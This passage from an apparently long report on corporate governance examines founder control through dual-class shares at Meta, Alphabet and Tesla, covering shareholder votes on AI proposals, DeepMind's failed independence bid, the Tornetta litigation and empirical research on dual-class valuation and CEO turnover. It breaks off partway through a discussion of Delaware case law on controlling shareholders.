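In April 2026, Page had 27.4% of Alphabet's votes and Brin had 25.3%, for a combined 52.7%. Brin has about 5.9% of the cash-flow rights. If Page also has one Class C share for each super-voting share, he has about 6.4%, and the two men together have roughly 12%. Class C shares, which have no votes, now make up 45% of all Alphabet's shares. Giving each of them one vote would reduce the founders' combined voting power to about 42%, on the same assumption about Page's holdings.

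### Votes at Alphabet, and on AI

Support for the equal-voting proposal at Alphabet has barely changed. The proposal won about 31% of the vote in 2023 (Alphabet, *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders*, 2023) and in 2025 (Alphabet, *Form 8-K*, 2025), and 31.1% in 2026.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by the data company sec-api.io, estimates that support for the equal-votes proposal was 95.9% without the super-voting shares. This assumes that every super-voting share opposed the proposal. That is riskier to assume than at Meta, because people other than the two founders own about a tenth of Alphabet's super-voting class. Subtracting only the founders' votes gives about 79%. The true figure for independent shareholders probably lies between the two, so a large majority of them want equal votes.

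The choice of method matters more for the vote on executive pay. According to the analysis, 40.7% of independent votes supported Alphabet's pay programme in 2026. Subtracting only the founders' votes raises support to just over half, so it is uncertain whether most independent votes went against the programme.

Proposals about AI get much less support than proposals for equal voting, even among independent shareholders. The most popular AI proposal at both companies in 2026 came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, which asked for a report on the risks of improperly using outside data to build AI. The overall column below shows the official results, and the other column excludes Zuckerberg's votes at Meta and all super-voting shares at Alphabet.

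| AI proposal, 2026 | Overall | Without controllers' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: report on AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta: assessment of chatbots' effects on data protection | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Alphabet: report on AI data use | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: make the audit committee responsible for AI oversight | 3.7% | 11.5% |

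All five proposals would have failed under equal voting too. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026. Glass Lewis, which advises institutions on how to vote, thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless the proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Several of these proposals asked only for a report, so the votes are weak evidence of whether shareholders would ever oppose a dangerous AI project. But they give no reason to think equal voting alone would have made either company more cautious about AI.

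### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

The most ambitious attempt to limit Google's control over AI came from inside the company. In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, for a reported £400 million. Its founders, including Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, worried about one company controlling very powerful AI, so they asked for two conditions of sale: a ban on military uses of their technology and an ethics board to oversee it.

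Google agreed but never published the ethics board's membership. According to Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024), the board met once, in 2015, at SpaceX's headquarters. Elon Musk took part and later that year helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor to DeepMind.

DeepMind's leaders then sought a separate legal structure for the laboratory. One option was a company limited by guarantee, a British form without shareholders that many charities use. Google would have kept funding DeepMind and using some of its work, while a board that included outsiders would have overseen DeepMind's most powerful systems. The talks went on for years. In May 2021, Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that Google had ended them and that DeepMind's managers had told staff in April. A review body made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work instead.

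DeepMind's founders were in a weak position after they sold the company to Google, which owned all of it and covered its losses. In 2019 alone, Google waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. The founders could threaten to leave, but only Google could decide whether to make DeepMind independent. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, to form Google DeepMind, and put Hassabis in charge. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

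Alphabet's outside shareholders had no say in any of this, and they probably wouldn't have helped DeepMind, because independence would have taken a very valuable laboratory partly out of their company's control. In this case, stronger shareholder rights could easily have worked against a safety measure.

### Bets that outsiders might have stopped

More cautious shareholders, if they had controlled the vote, might have reversed some decisions that turned out well for Meta and Google. In 2006, while Facebook was still private, Zuckerberg turned down Yahoo's offer of about $1 billion, although some of his investors and managers wanted to sell. Meta is now worth more than a thousand times as much. Also in 2006, Google paid $1.65 billion for YouTube, which earned little and faced serious copyright claims. YouTube's advertising brought in $40.4 billion in 2025. Google Cloud lost $5.6 billion in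 2020 and made an operating profit of $13.9 billion in 2025.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, comes closer than these examples to showing that outside shareholders would have decided differently. In November 2022, the hedge fund TCI, a large Alphabet shareholder, wrote to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Waymo had not justified its cost and that Alphabet should reduce Waymo's losses dramatically. Alphabet kept funding it. In February 2026, Waymo raised $16 billion from investors who valued it at $126 billion. If TCI had been able to threaten the board with a takeover or a contested election, Waymo might have been much smaller by then.

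The obvious counterexample is Reality Labs, which lost about $53 billion from 2023 to 2025. Gerstner's limit would have kept total metaverse spending to $15 billion. Alphabet's experimental businesses, including Waymo, lost $7.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $1.5 billion. The 2004 letter anticipated many failures, so neither one expensive failure nor one success shows whether it was right.

Long-term investments don't always require super-voting shares. Amazon has a single class of stock, and its shareholders tolerated years of thin profits while it built warehouses and a cloud business larger than Google's. Jeff Bezos had to keep persuading them that the spending would pay off, whereas super-voting shares let Zuckerberg, Page and Brin keep spending even when they can't persuade other shareholders.

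## Why do boards and large investors defer to founders?

Founders can also dominate a company without super-voting shares. Tesla has a single class of stock, and Elon Musk owned 21.9% of it when the board approved a new pay plan for him in January 2018. The plan offered him options on up to 12% of Tesla's shares in 12 equal portions, one for each time Tesla's market value rose by another $50 billion and the company met a revenue or profit target. The plan could pay him up to $55.8 billion. Its estimated value when granted was $2.6 billion, about 250 times the median plan at comparable companies.

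Tesla shareholder Richard Tornetta sued, and in *Tornetta v. Musk*, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick (2024) of Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled that Musk had controlled Tesla, at least for this plan. She based this partly on his shares. Because many shareholders don't vote, she estimated that anyone opposing Musk needed about 71% of the votes held by others, and more than 93% to change certain bylaws that required a supermajority. But she put more weight on his standing as founder, chairman and chief executive, and on how his directors behaved.

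### How Tesla's board became captive

Tesla's directors had the legal power to reject the plan, offer Musk half as much or look for another chief executive. A board that has such powers but does not use them against its leader is called a captive board. The evidence at trial included several reasons why a board might become captive.

Musk and his friends had a large say in choosing directors. He, his brother Kimbal and the investor Antonio Gracias recruited the media executive James Murdoch after a family holiday together. Gracias also recommended Linda Johnson Rice, a friend from Chicago. Ira Ehrenpreis, a venture capitalist who had known the Musk brothers for more than 15 years, chaired both the committee that nominated directors and the one that set Musk's pay.

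Some directors also had a great deal to lose by falling out with Musk. Gracias spent Christmases and holidays with him, and had once lent him $1 million but later could not recall whether he had charged interest. Gracias and his fund had made billions of dollars from Musk's companies, often through investments they could make only because Musk personally invited them. Ehrenpreis had at least $75 million in Musk's other companies, and his seat on Tesla's board helped him raise money for his own funds.

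Robyn Denholm had no personal ties to Musk, but most of her wealth came from her pay as a Tesla director. She sold some of her stock options for $280 million in 2021 and 2022, which she called "life-changing". In 2018 she could not have counted on that much, but she acknowledged that her Tesla pay already mattered to her. McCormick did not find that Musk had set directors' pay to buy their loyalty. Pay also does not explain the whole board's behaviour, since Johnson Rice let her options expire and Murdoch received only about $35,000 in cash for 2017 and 2018.

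Directors also relied on Musk's subordinates for information. Tesla's general counsel, Todd Maron, reported to Musk and had been his divorce lawyer. Maron carried messages between Musk and the pay committee. His team drew up the timetable and many of the documents, and was modelling Musk's proposal before the committee had discussed any terms. When an outside pay consultant asked for more time, Ehrenpreis refused. The committee never compared the plan with what other companies paid, a routine step that would have revealed how unusual the plan was.

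Finally, the directors worried about losing Musk's attention, because he was also running several other companies. Tesla had not identified a possible successor, which must have made the prospect of losing him more alarming. Yet Musk testified that he would have stayed even if shareholders had rejected the plan. He already owned enough shares to gain over $10 billion from every $50 billion rise in Tesla's value. The plan did not require him to spend any particular amount of time at Tesla, and McCormick found that the board never asked whether it needed the plan to keep him.

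Nobody bargained with Musk over the size of the award. He first asked for up to 15% of the company, and the committee worked from that figure for about six months until he lowered it himself. He testified that this was "me negotiating against myself".

Tesla's board also deferred to Musk on matters other than pay. In 2018, Musk settled fraud charges with the SEC over a tweet about taking Tesla private. Under the settlement, he gave up the chairmanship and had to clear certain public statements with a company lawyer, and Tesla agreed to add two independent directors. He later testified that he decided which tweets to submit, waited as long as he saw fit, and posted if he got no reply. Denholm, who had replaced him as chair at his request, knew about this and described it as self-regulating.

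### What the courts did with the award

About 73% of the votes not held by the Musk brothers were in favor of the plan in 2018. McCormick gave that result little weight because Tesla had wrongly told shareholders that key directors were independent. She found that the defendants had failed the entire fairness test and cancelled the award. Shareholders approved the plan a second time, but she declined to reinstate it, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Superstar CEOs and the Limits of Fiduciary Law* (2025).

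In December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's award, which was by then worth more than $100 billion, according to the law firm Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*. O'Connell (2025), in *Current Month (December 2025)*, reports that the justices held that cancellation was the wrong remedy but had "varying views" on whether the defendants were liable. Tornetta received $1 in nominal damages. The court did not decide whether the plan was fair or whether McCormick's conclusions about the board were correct.

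Delaware's legislature has narrowed its definition of a controlling shareholder. *No 'DExit'* (Manabat, 2026) argues that the new definition leaves out chief executives whose power does not come mainly from their shares.

### The superstar chief executive

Replacing Musk's friends on the board with directors who had no ties to him might not have changed much. Hamdani and Kastiel (2023), in *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law*, argue that even directors who are loyal to shareholders and have no ties to the chief executive will defer to a "superstar CEO", one they consider irreplaceable. A director may doubt the CEO's plan but reason that the CEO's judgment has so far been better than everyone else's. The director may also fear that a refusal would drive the CEO away and that shareholders would blame the board. The argument applies even if the CEO is replaceable, as long as directors and investors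 believe otherwise.

Netflix and Oracle fit this account. Reed Hastings, Netflix's co-founder and long-time chief executive, owned less than 2% of the company. Between 2013 and 2020, its shareholders gave majority support to 25 proposals to change its governance. The company disregarded them, and shareholders kept re-electing Hastings. Netflix agreed to reforms only in early 2022, around the time its share price fell sharply. At Oracle, a majority voted against founder Larry Ellison's pay six years in a row, even though he held about a quarter of the shares. Shareholders re-elected him to the board by wide margins at the same meetings.

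Hamdani and Kastiel also cite a statistical study that used business awards to identify superstar chief executives. It found that shareholders, particularly mutual funds, were more likely to side with management when the chief executive had won such awards. Their support could be sensible rather than timid, since award winners tend to have done well and their investors may have less to complain about.

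The theory is hard to disprove because it can explain obedience as faith in the founder and rebellion as the loss of that faith. It also can't account for every case of deference. Hamdani and Kastiel review other research which found that share prices rose on average when older, long-serving and entrenched chief executives departed suddenly. Investors evidently thought those companies would be better off under someone else, yet the boards had kept these executives on. Friendship, pay and habit are likelier explanations for those boards' deference.

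Hamdani and Kastiel expect a superstar's power to end when investors lose faith, or when the person does more damage than they are worth. If investors think a chief executive accounts for 5% of a company's value, they will put up with misconduct that costs the company less than that, which would be $50 billion at a company worth $1 trillion. Harm to the public counts towards this limit only if it lowers the company's value, so investors might tolerate a superstar who endangers outsiders as long as the business does well.

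### Index funds and the 2025 award

Large investors have their own reasons not to challenge a founder. Suppose a fund manager's index funds hold $60 billion of one company's shares and charge clients 0.05% a year. If a campaign against the founder raised the share price by 2%, clients would gain $1.2 billion, but the manager would collect only $600,000 more in annual fees. Rival index funds would gain just as much without paying for the campaign. If the founder quit and the price fell by 20%, clients would lose $12 billion and might well blame the manager.

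These incentives help explain why index funds seldom initiate challenges to founders, but not why investors vote for what a founder wants when voting against it would take almost no effort or money. Tesla's 2025 shareholder meeting suggests that belief in the founder matters more in those votes.

In September 2025, Tesla's board proposed awarding Elon Musk up to 12% of the company's voting shares over ten years. The award would be worth almost $1 trillion if he met every target (Grogan-Fenn, 2025, *Tesla Trillion*). According to the pay consultancy Meridian Compensation Partners (2025), a special committee of the board had concluded that Tesla needed to retain Musk and that a very large grant of shares was the best way to do it. The two main shareholder advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, both recommended voting against the award. Glass Lewis (2025) called it "excessively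 dilutive", meaning that it would shrink other investors' stakes too much.

In an October letter, Tesla (2025) told shareholders that the fundamental question was whether they wanted to "retain Elon as Tesla's CEO". On November 6, shareholders approved Musk's pay award with more than 75% of the votes cast. The announced total did not separate out Musk's own shares, so it isn't directly comparable with the 73% in the 2018 vote.

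Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Investors Reject Proposals to Trim Use of Texas Laws* reports that the same shareholders also backed a proposal to elect every director annually, which the board had opposed. They were willing to defy the board when Musk's future was not at stake.

### Why venture investors go easy on founders

Venture capital funds, which invest in young private companies, have much stronger incentives to supervise than index funds do. They hold large stakes, often have board seats and keep a substantial part of any profit. In the 1980s and 1990s, they routinely replaced founders with experienced managers before a company listed. *Ousted*, by Aran and Pollman, describes how this changed after the dotcom crash. Start-up costs fell, new sources of capital appeared, and Microsoft and Amazon had thrived under their founders. Many venture firms then adopted "founder-friendly" policies,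 or at least accepted founders' terms.

A venture fund's returns usually depend on a few very successful investments, so missing one can cost far more than backing a bad founder. A fund that puts $20 million into a start-up can lose at most $20 million, but if it passes up the same investment in a company whose value grows a hundredfold, it forgoes a profit of almost $2 billion. Founders talk to each other about investors, and a firm known for firing founders may not hear about the next promising company. A partner who thinks a founder should go therefore has to weigh that company's interests against the firm's chances of investing in others.

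Competition for the best start-ups adds to this pressure. When a funding round is over-subscribed, investors offer more money than the company wants to take, and the founder can choose among them. An investor who insists on a board seat or veto rights may lose their place in the round to one who doesn't. Some founders have used this bargaining power to obtain both super-voting shares and extra board seats while their companies were still private.

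Venture investors have the most leverage when a company is short of money. They usually invest in stages, so they can refuse the next instalment, and new investors will want to know why. According to Aran and Pollman, this threat often gives them more influence than their votes do. The threat is much weaker when other investors are eager to take their place.

### Uber in 2017

Travis Kalanick co-founded the ride-hailing company Uber and, as chief executive, made it one of the world's most valuable private companies. Investors had heard concerns about his conduct and the company's culture since 2014 but continued to support him. In early 2017, Uber faced many sexual-harassment complaints and a lawsuit in which Waymo accused it of stealing driverless-car technology. The board still supported Kalanick that March. In June, several large investors demanded that he resign, and he did.

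This is a real counterexample to the idea that investors always defer, although it took them three years to act. Uber differed from Tesla in several ways:

- Uber was making heavy losses and relied on outside capital, so its investors could threaten its future funding. By 2025, Tesla could pay for its operations without new money from shareholders.
- A handful of venture investors held large stakes in Uber and could agree on a demand among themselves. Tesla's shares were spread across the public market.
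- The scandals threatened Uber's staff, legal position and hopes of listing, and another manager could plausibly run the business that Kalanick had built. Tesla's board told shareholders that its future depended on Musk.

The scandals probably also made it safer for venture firms to act, since other founders were less likely to see Kalanick's removal as a betrayal.

Aran and Pollman find that many founders, like Kalanick, have resigned under pressure despite holding significant or even controlling votes. Poor results, legal trouble and angry employees can make staying on worse for a founder than leaving, especially if most of the founder's wealth is in the company's shares. Adams and Ferreira also find no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay in office longer than those of companies with one class of shares. But the two groups of companies differ in other ways, so extra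 votes may still make a difference.

Musk's worry about building a "robot army" at Tesla and then being ousted suggests he knows that investors can change their minds. As long as most shareholders think Tesla can't do without him, he hardly needs more votes to keep his job. He would need them if that belief faded, and he could still vote any shares he had earned under the 2025 award. McCormick's estimate for his 21.9% stake indicates that he could be very hard to outvote with much less than a majority.

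## Is founder control good or bad for shareholders?

Most outside shareholders at Meta and Alphabet vote for equal voting rights, yet investors keep buying shares in companies whose founders can outvote them. Legal scholars have two opposing theories of what those investors gain or lose. Economists have tested the theories using data on share prices, profits and the careers of chief executives, with conflicting results. A 2026 review by Adams and Ferreira found this research inconclusive on whether dual-class shares make companies more or less valuable.

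### A strategy that investors cannot judge

Goshen and Hamdani (2016), in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, argue that founders want control so that they can carry out plans other people doubt. They define a vision as any business strategy that the founder "genuinely believes will produce an above-market rate of return". The founder may be unable to prove that the plan works until the company has carried it out. Investors who backed it at first can lose confidence halfway, when the company has spent the money and has no results yet, and control lets the founder continue despite their doubts.

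Suppose a project costs $4 billion and will return either $12 billion or nothing. It is worth doing if the chance of success is above one in three. The founder, who knows the technology, puts the chance at one in two, while investors put it at one in five. The founder expects an average profit of $2 billion, and the investors expect an average loss of $1.6 billion. If the investors held most of the votes, they would probably stop the project. If the founder's estimate is the better one, stopping it would hurt the investors too, because every share has the same claim on the profit.

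That equal claim is central to the theory. Goshen and Hamdani argue that controllers mainly want to make the company more valuable for everyone, while critics of founder control usually assume that controllers want a larger share of its value. Goshen and Hamdani conclude that the law should protect a controller's freedom to pursue that goal as well as minority shareholders' right to fair treatment.

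None of this shows that founders' estimates are usually better than investors'. A founder who sincerely believes in a hopeless project also has a vision in this sense, and super-voting shares protect that founder just as well.

### Control with a small stake

The manager of a company with scattered shareholders may own very little of it but can lose the job. A majority owner can't lose the job but pays for most of any mistake. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2018), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, argue that a small-minority controller faces neither kind of discipline. (Bebchuk also submitted an expert report in the lawsuit over Facebook's non-voting shares.)

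Their argument rests on a simple calculation. Suppose a controller with a fraction *a* of the cash-flow rights can choose a project that costs the company *L* but gives the controller a private benefit *B*, which other shareholders don't share. The controller bears only *aL* of the loss, and so gains from the project whenever:

*B* > *aL*

A controller with 10% of the cash-flow rights would gain from a project that brought them $150 million and cost the company $1 billion, because their share of the loss would be only $100 million. The largest company loss a controller would accept equals their private benefit divided by their share of the cash-flow rights. For a private benefit of $100 million, that is $400 million for someone with a 25% stake and $2 billion for someone with 5%. The acceptable loss rises fastest when the stake is already small. Selling down from 50% to 45% raises it by about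 $22 million, while going from 10% to 5% raises it by $1 billion.

Zuckerberg owns 13.5% of Meta, so he would gain from a decision that cost the company up to $7.40 for each dollar of private benefit he received. For Musk, who owns about 42% of SpaceX, the limit is $2.40.

The private benefit can be non-financial, such as the satisfaction of running a larger company, or of staying on as chief executive when someone else would do better. Courts rarely second-guess such choices.

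At very large companies, though, even a small stake is worth a great deal. If a $1 trillion company loses 1% of its value, an owner of 13.5% loses about $1.35 billion, far more than any private jet is worth. Zuckerberg's share of the $53 billion that Reality Labs lost from 2023 to 2025 was about $7 billion before tax. He probably expected the spending to pay off, as Goshen and Hamdani's theory would suggest, rather than doing it for his own pleasure, but the loss to other shareholders was the same either way.

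Bebchuk and Kastiel also worry that the best person to lead a company when it lists may not be the best 20 years later, after the technology and the business have changed. Super-voting shares can keep founders in control after they are no longer able to lead well, and founders' equity stakes usually shrink in the meantime. At a substantial majority of the dual-class companies Bebchuk and Kastiel examined, the controller could sell down to less than 10% of the equity and keep a majority of the votes. Snap's two co-founders could each go as low as 1.4%.

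### How value changes with a company's age

Most studies of value use Tobin's *q*, the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets. A higher *q* means investors expect the company to earn more from those assets.

In *Extreme Governance*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) assembled the first comprehensive data on American dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash-flow rights. Tobin's *q*, a measure of a company's market value relative to its assets, was higher where insiders had more of the cash-flow rights and lower where they had more of the votes. It was also lower where the gap between the two was wider.

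The three then tried to separate cause from correlation by using factors that should influence a company's choice of share structure without directly affecting its value, such as whether it bore a person's name. The result for votes almost disappeared, while the result for cash-flow rights generally held up. Adams and Ferreira doubt the method because a personal name often indicates a founding family, which may affect value directly. Still, the cash-flow result fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's formula, in which the damage a controller does depends on the size of their stake.

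Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, looked for the damage itself at up to 503 dual-class companies between 1995 and 2003. Insiders there held on average 67% of the votes and 39% of the cash-flow rights. Where the ratio of votes to cash-flow rights was higher:

- investors put a lower value on each extra dollar of the company's cash;
- the chief executive earned more;
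- the share price reacted worse when the company announced an acquisition;
- large capital spending did less for shareholders.

All four results match what Bebchuk and Kastiel would predict, but they are correlations. The ratio also rises both when insiders gain votes and when they sell shares, so it doesn't separate the two.

Family and media businesses dominated the dual-class companies of that period. Later research includes more founder-led technology companies and finds that the relative valuation of dual-class companies changes as they age. *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2024) matched 563 dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019 with similar single-class ones. At the end of the listing year, the dual-class companies had an average *q* of 3.20, compared with 2.81 for the single-class companies, a premium of about 14%. The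 premium lasted about six years and then turned into a discount. Only companies with a founder-manager younger than 49 had the initial premium. The later discount appeared mainly where the gap between insiders' votes and cash-flow rights had widened.

Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, explain this pattern with a model that draws on both theories. A founder puts more effort into work that is valuable only inside one company if shareholders can't dismiss them once it is done. But a secure founder also diverts part of the cash flow, and that part grows with time in office. After *t* years it is:

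*b* = *φ*(1 − e^(−*τt*))

Here *φ* is the ceiling and *τ* is the speed at which the founder becomes entrenched. If the founder's extra effort raises cash flow by 10%, outside shareholders receive more than they would under equal votes as long as the founder diverts less than one-eleventh of the total. The share price falls before diversion reaches that level because investors anticipate it.

To test the model, Kim and colleagues compared 186 American companies that switched to dual-class shares, and 224 that switched from them to equal votes, with companies that kept their existing structure. In the year of a switch to dual-class shares, *q* rose by 0.21 relative to the comparison group. It stayed higher for about five years, but the difference was gone by the tenth year. Citations of the companies' patents, the study's measure of founders' effort, also rose and stayed higher. Switches to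 equal votes had roughly the opposite effects.

Measuring each company's value against its own past gives stronger evidence than comparing different companies. But stock exchanges now bar most switches to dual-class shares, so many of the switches studied are probably decades old. A 2019 version of the research found that innovation weakened as dual-class companies aged, so the lasting rise in patents is less settled than the fading premium.

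If the pattern holds for today's technology companies, Meta and Alphabet are well past the age at which the premium usually disappears. SpaceX is harder to place because these studies count age from the year of listing, and SpaceX was already 24 years old, with a founder in his mid-fifties, when it listed in 2026.

Normal returns after listing don't show that founder control is harmless, because investors may have paid less for their shares. If they expect a founder to waste a tenth of a company's value, they may pay $90 for a share that would otherwise cost $100. They can then earn a normal return on their $90 even though the waste occurs, and the founder bears the cost by selling shares for less. In *What's in a Vote?*, Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008) studied 2,622 companies that listed between 1990 and 1998. They found that the 253 dual-class companies sold at lower prices relative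 to their earnings, but their later returns were not abnormally low. Gompers and his co-authors also found no reliable abnormal returns.

In *Dual Class Shares*, Anderson and colleagues (2023) studied large American companies from 2001 to 2017. They found that holders of low-vote shares in family-controlled dual-class companies earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than shareholders of single-class companies without family control. They interpret the difference as compensation for the risk of mistreatment, but Adams and Ferreira point out that it could equally reflect the founders' skill.

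### Do founders hold on to their jobs for longer?

When the ride-hailing company Lyft listed in 2019, its two co-founders had shares with 20 votes each and together held about 48% of the votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel warned that the founders' control could last "five or six decades". Four years after the listing, one of the founders, Logan Green, stepped down as chief executive, and an outsider replaced him.

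*CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2025) examined whether Lyft was unusual. It followed 79 venture-backed dual-class companies that listed between 2002 and 2020, and matched each with two similar single-class companies. The median chief executive lasted 5.6 years after listing at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the single-class ones. Acquisitions explain the difference, because buyers acquired 32% of the single-class companies but only 16% of the dual-class ones. Excluding acquisitions, chief executives left at about the same rate in both groups, between 7% and 8% a year.

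Aran and colleagues also estimate that poor performance accounted for 66% of chief executive departures at dual-class companies and 59% at other companies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chief executives with more votes were no less likely to lose their jobs after bad results.

These findings weaken but don't refute the claim that nobody can remove a founder with super-voting shares. Dual-class companies are taken over half as often, so the structure may still protect weak managers. Share prices tended to rise when a dual-class company announced a new chief executive without being acquired, while at single-class companies they fell or barely moved. Aran's group suggests that dual-class companies change leaders only when the expected gain is large, in which case some probably wait too long.

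Adams and Ferreira cover far more companies. Their main sample has 3,290 operating companies that listed in the United States between 2000 and 2025. They could follow the chief executive at 2,512 of these, including 466 with dual-class shares. They estimated how long a chief executive could expect to stay in the job during the first ten years after the company listed.

| Chief executive at listing | Single-class (years) | Dual-class (years) | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
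|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.53 | 6.24 | −0.29 | −0.73 to +0.17 |
| Founders | 7.12 | 7.25 | +0.13 | −0.50 to +0.76 |
| Non-founders | 6.14 | 5.38 | −0.76 | −1.34 to −0.18 |

Founders stayed more than a year longer than other chief executives, whatever the share structure. Extra votes had no detectable effect on how long founders stayed. Acquired companies drop out of this sample, so the estimates leave out the effect of fewer takeovers, as does the second comparison by Aran's group.

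The result also depends somewhat on the period. Among companies that had listed by 2015, Adams and Ferreira found that founders with dual-class shares had stayed a simple average of 8.3 years so far, compared with 6.1 for other founders. The comparison includes only 61 dual-class founders, and Adams and Ferreira regard the cutoff as arbitrary. They found 21 dual-class founders who were still chief executive at least 11 years after listing, and suspect that a few such cases have shaped the popular impression. For AI, however, those few cases matter more than the average, because one of these founders, Mark Zuckerberg, runs a frontier developer.

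Adams and Ferreira also find that dual-class and single-class boards look much alike. Across all the years in their data, dual-class boards averaged 8.5 members and single-class boards 8.1. Non-executives held 81% of the seats on dual-class boards and 84% on single-class boards, and the directors' ages and numbers of outside directorships were almost identical. These measures can't show whether the founder controls the board, since a director who is a close friend of the founder counts as a non-executive. Baran and Forst (2015), in *Disproportionate Insider Control and Board of Director Characteristics*, studied 189 dual-class companies. They found that boards were less independent, and had more employees and family members, at companies where insiders' voting rights exceeded their cash-flow rights by a wider margin.

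Length of service may be the wrong measure. Adams and Ferreira suggest that founders may want super-voting shares so they can act freely on their ideas while in charge, rather than to stay in the job longer.

### How extra votes could help a better manager take over

Some theorists argue that separating votes from cash-flow rights can make a leader easier to replace. In their review, Adams and Ferreira give particular weight to the model in *Unbundling Ownership and Control* (2015), which Ferreira wrote with Ornelas and Turner.

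Suppose a founder owns 30% of a company that would be worth $10 billion under the founder and $12 billion under an outsider. Each knows their own ability but can't verify the other's. If control comes only with the founder's shares, the outsider has to buy them. The shares are worth $3 billion with the founder in charge and $3.6 billion with the outsider, so any price in between would benefit both. But the founder has a reason to exaggerate the company's value under present management to get a higher price. If the founder asks for $3.8 billion, the sale fails and the weaker manager stays.

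Now suppose the founder and the outsider can transfer control without selling any shares. Each states how much the company would be worth under their own leadership, and whoever gives the higher figure takes charge. The founder keeps the 30% stake, which rises from $3 billion to $3.6 billion if the outsider takes over. If the founder exaggerated to stay in charge, the stake would remain at $3 billion, so the founder does best by telling the truth.

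This simple version assumes that control affects its holder only through the value of their shares. A founder who also enjoys being in charge, the private benefit that worries Bebchuk and Kastiel, might give a false figure to keep control. Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner allow for such conflicts by requiring the controller to keep a minimum stake. Votes then can't change hands entirely separately from shares, and a good transfer of control may be impossible if the founder starts with too large a stake. In practice, super-voting shares usually convert into ordinary shares when sold, so a founder can often pass control to a buyer only by agreeing to sell the whole company.

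The evidence is mixed. *Large Shareholder Diversification, Corporate Risk Taking, and the Benefits of Changing to Differential Voting Rights* (Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka, 2012) followed 142 companies that adopted dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998. Buyers had acquired about half of them by 2004, the same rate as for comparable single-class companies. Among the newer venture-backed companies that Aran's group studied, dual-class companies were half as likely to be acquired as single-class ones. Super-voting shares need not block a change of control, but they may well do so at founder-led technology companies.

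### Why cause is hard to establish

Founders choose their share structure, and those with the most promising companies can demand the most control. Investors may pay a high price for such a company because of its prospects rather than its founder's votes. Researchers can match companies by size, industry and profit, but not by the quality of an untested idea.

A change imposed on companies from outside would be a better test. Moortgat and colleagues (2025), in *Is There a Life-Cycle in Dual-Class Valuation?*, studied such a change in Belgium, where dual-class companies made up half the stock market's value in 1930. Parliament abolished the structure in 1934. Share prices rose at companies that had adopted it after they were founded and fell slightly at those that had used it from the start. That resembles the American pattern, in which young companies benefit more from dual-class shares than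 mature ones, but evidence from interwar Belgium may not apply to Silicon Valley.

Most studies also assume that a founder who couldn't have super-voting shares would list with equal votes. Eldar (2023) argues in *Dual-Class IPOs* that the founder would often list later or stay private instead. Private companies disclose much less, and investors in the blood-testing company Theranos and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX learned of fraud only after the damage was done. When the office-rental company WeWork planned a dual-class listing in 2019, its listing documents led investors to question its valuation, and its founder, Adam Neumann, had to step down. If Eldar is right, a ban on super-voting shares could leave some investors with less information and no more control. Theranos and FTX are extreme examples, though, and don't show how private companies usually perform.

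### What share prices leave out

Even a perfect study of Tobin's *q* would measure only how founder control affects investors. Suppose a company can launch a product that will earn $2 billion and do $5 billion of harm to people who own no shares. Unless lawsuits, regulation or lost customers make the company pay for that harm, the launch raises its value, and a researcher would count the launch as a success.

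Founder control could make such harm more or less likely. In the formula *B* > *aL*, the private benefit *B* can also be a clear conscience, and the loss *L* can be profit that the company gives up to protect the public. By the earlier calculation, Zuckerberg could give up $7.40 of Meta's profits for each dollar of private benefit he got from doing so. A founder with a small stake and most of the votes can therefore make other shareholders pay most of the cost of either caution or reckless ambition.

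## What did Delaware change in 2025 about suing controlling shareholders?

In March 2025, Delaware's legislature replaced much of what the state's courts had decided over half a century about how closely to examine deals between a company and its controlling shareholders. Such deals are the most direct way for controlling shareholders to profit at other shareholders' expense. They can sell the company an asset for too much, buy one from it for too little, or force the other shareholders to sell out cheaply.

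### How the courts came to require two approvals

Pacces (2026), in *What Europe can learn from the law & economics of Delaware SB 21*, traces the earlier law from *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971). In that case, the Delaware Supreme Court reserved entire fairness review for deals in which a controller takes something at minority shareholders' expense. A parent company could make its subsidiary pay large dividends because every shareholder received the same amount per share.

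*Weinberger v. UOP* (1983) concerned a freezeout, in which a controller buys out the other shareholders whether or not they want to sell. The court applied entire fairness, with the burden of proof on the controller. In *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994), the court held that approval by an independent committee of directors, or by a majority of the independent shareholders, moved the burden of proof to whoever was suing. Getting both approvals gave the controller no further benefit, because the judges thought a controller's power would influence directors and shareholders alike. Controllers therefore had little reason to add a shareholder vote to committee approval, which was easier to get.

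The courts gave them a reason in *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), known as *MFW*. A freezeout would get the protection of the business judgment rule if it met six conditions:

- the controller made the deal depend on both approvals from the start;
- the committee was independent;
- the committee could hire its own advisers and refuse the deal for good;
- the committee took proper care;
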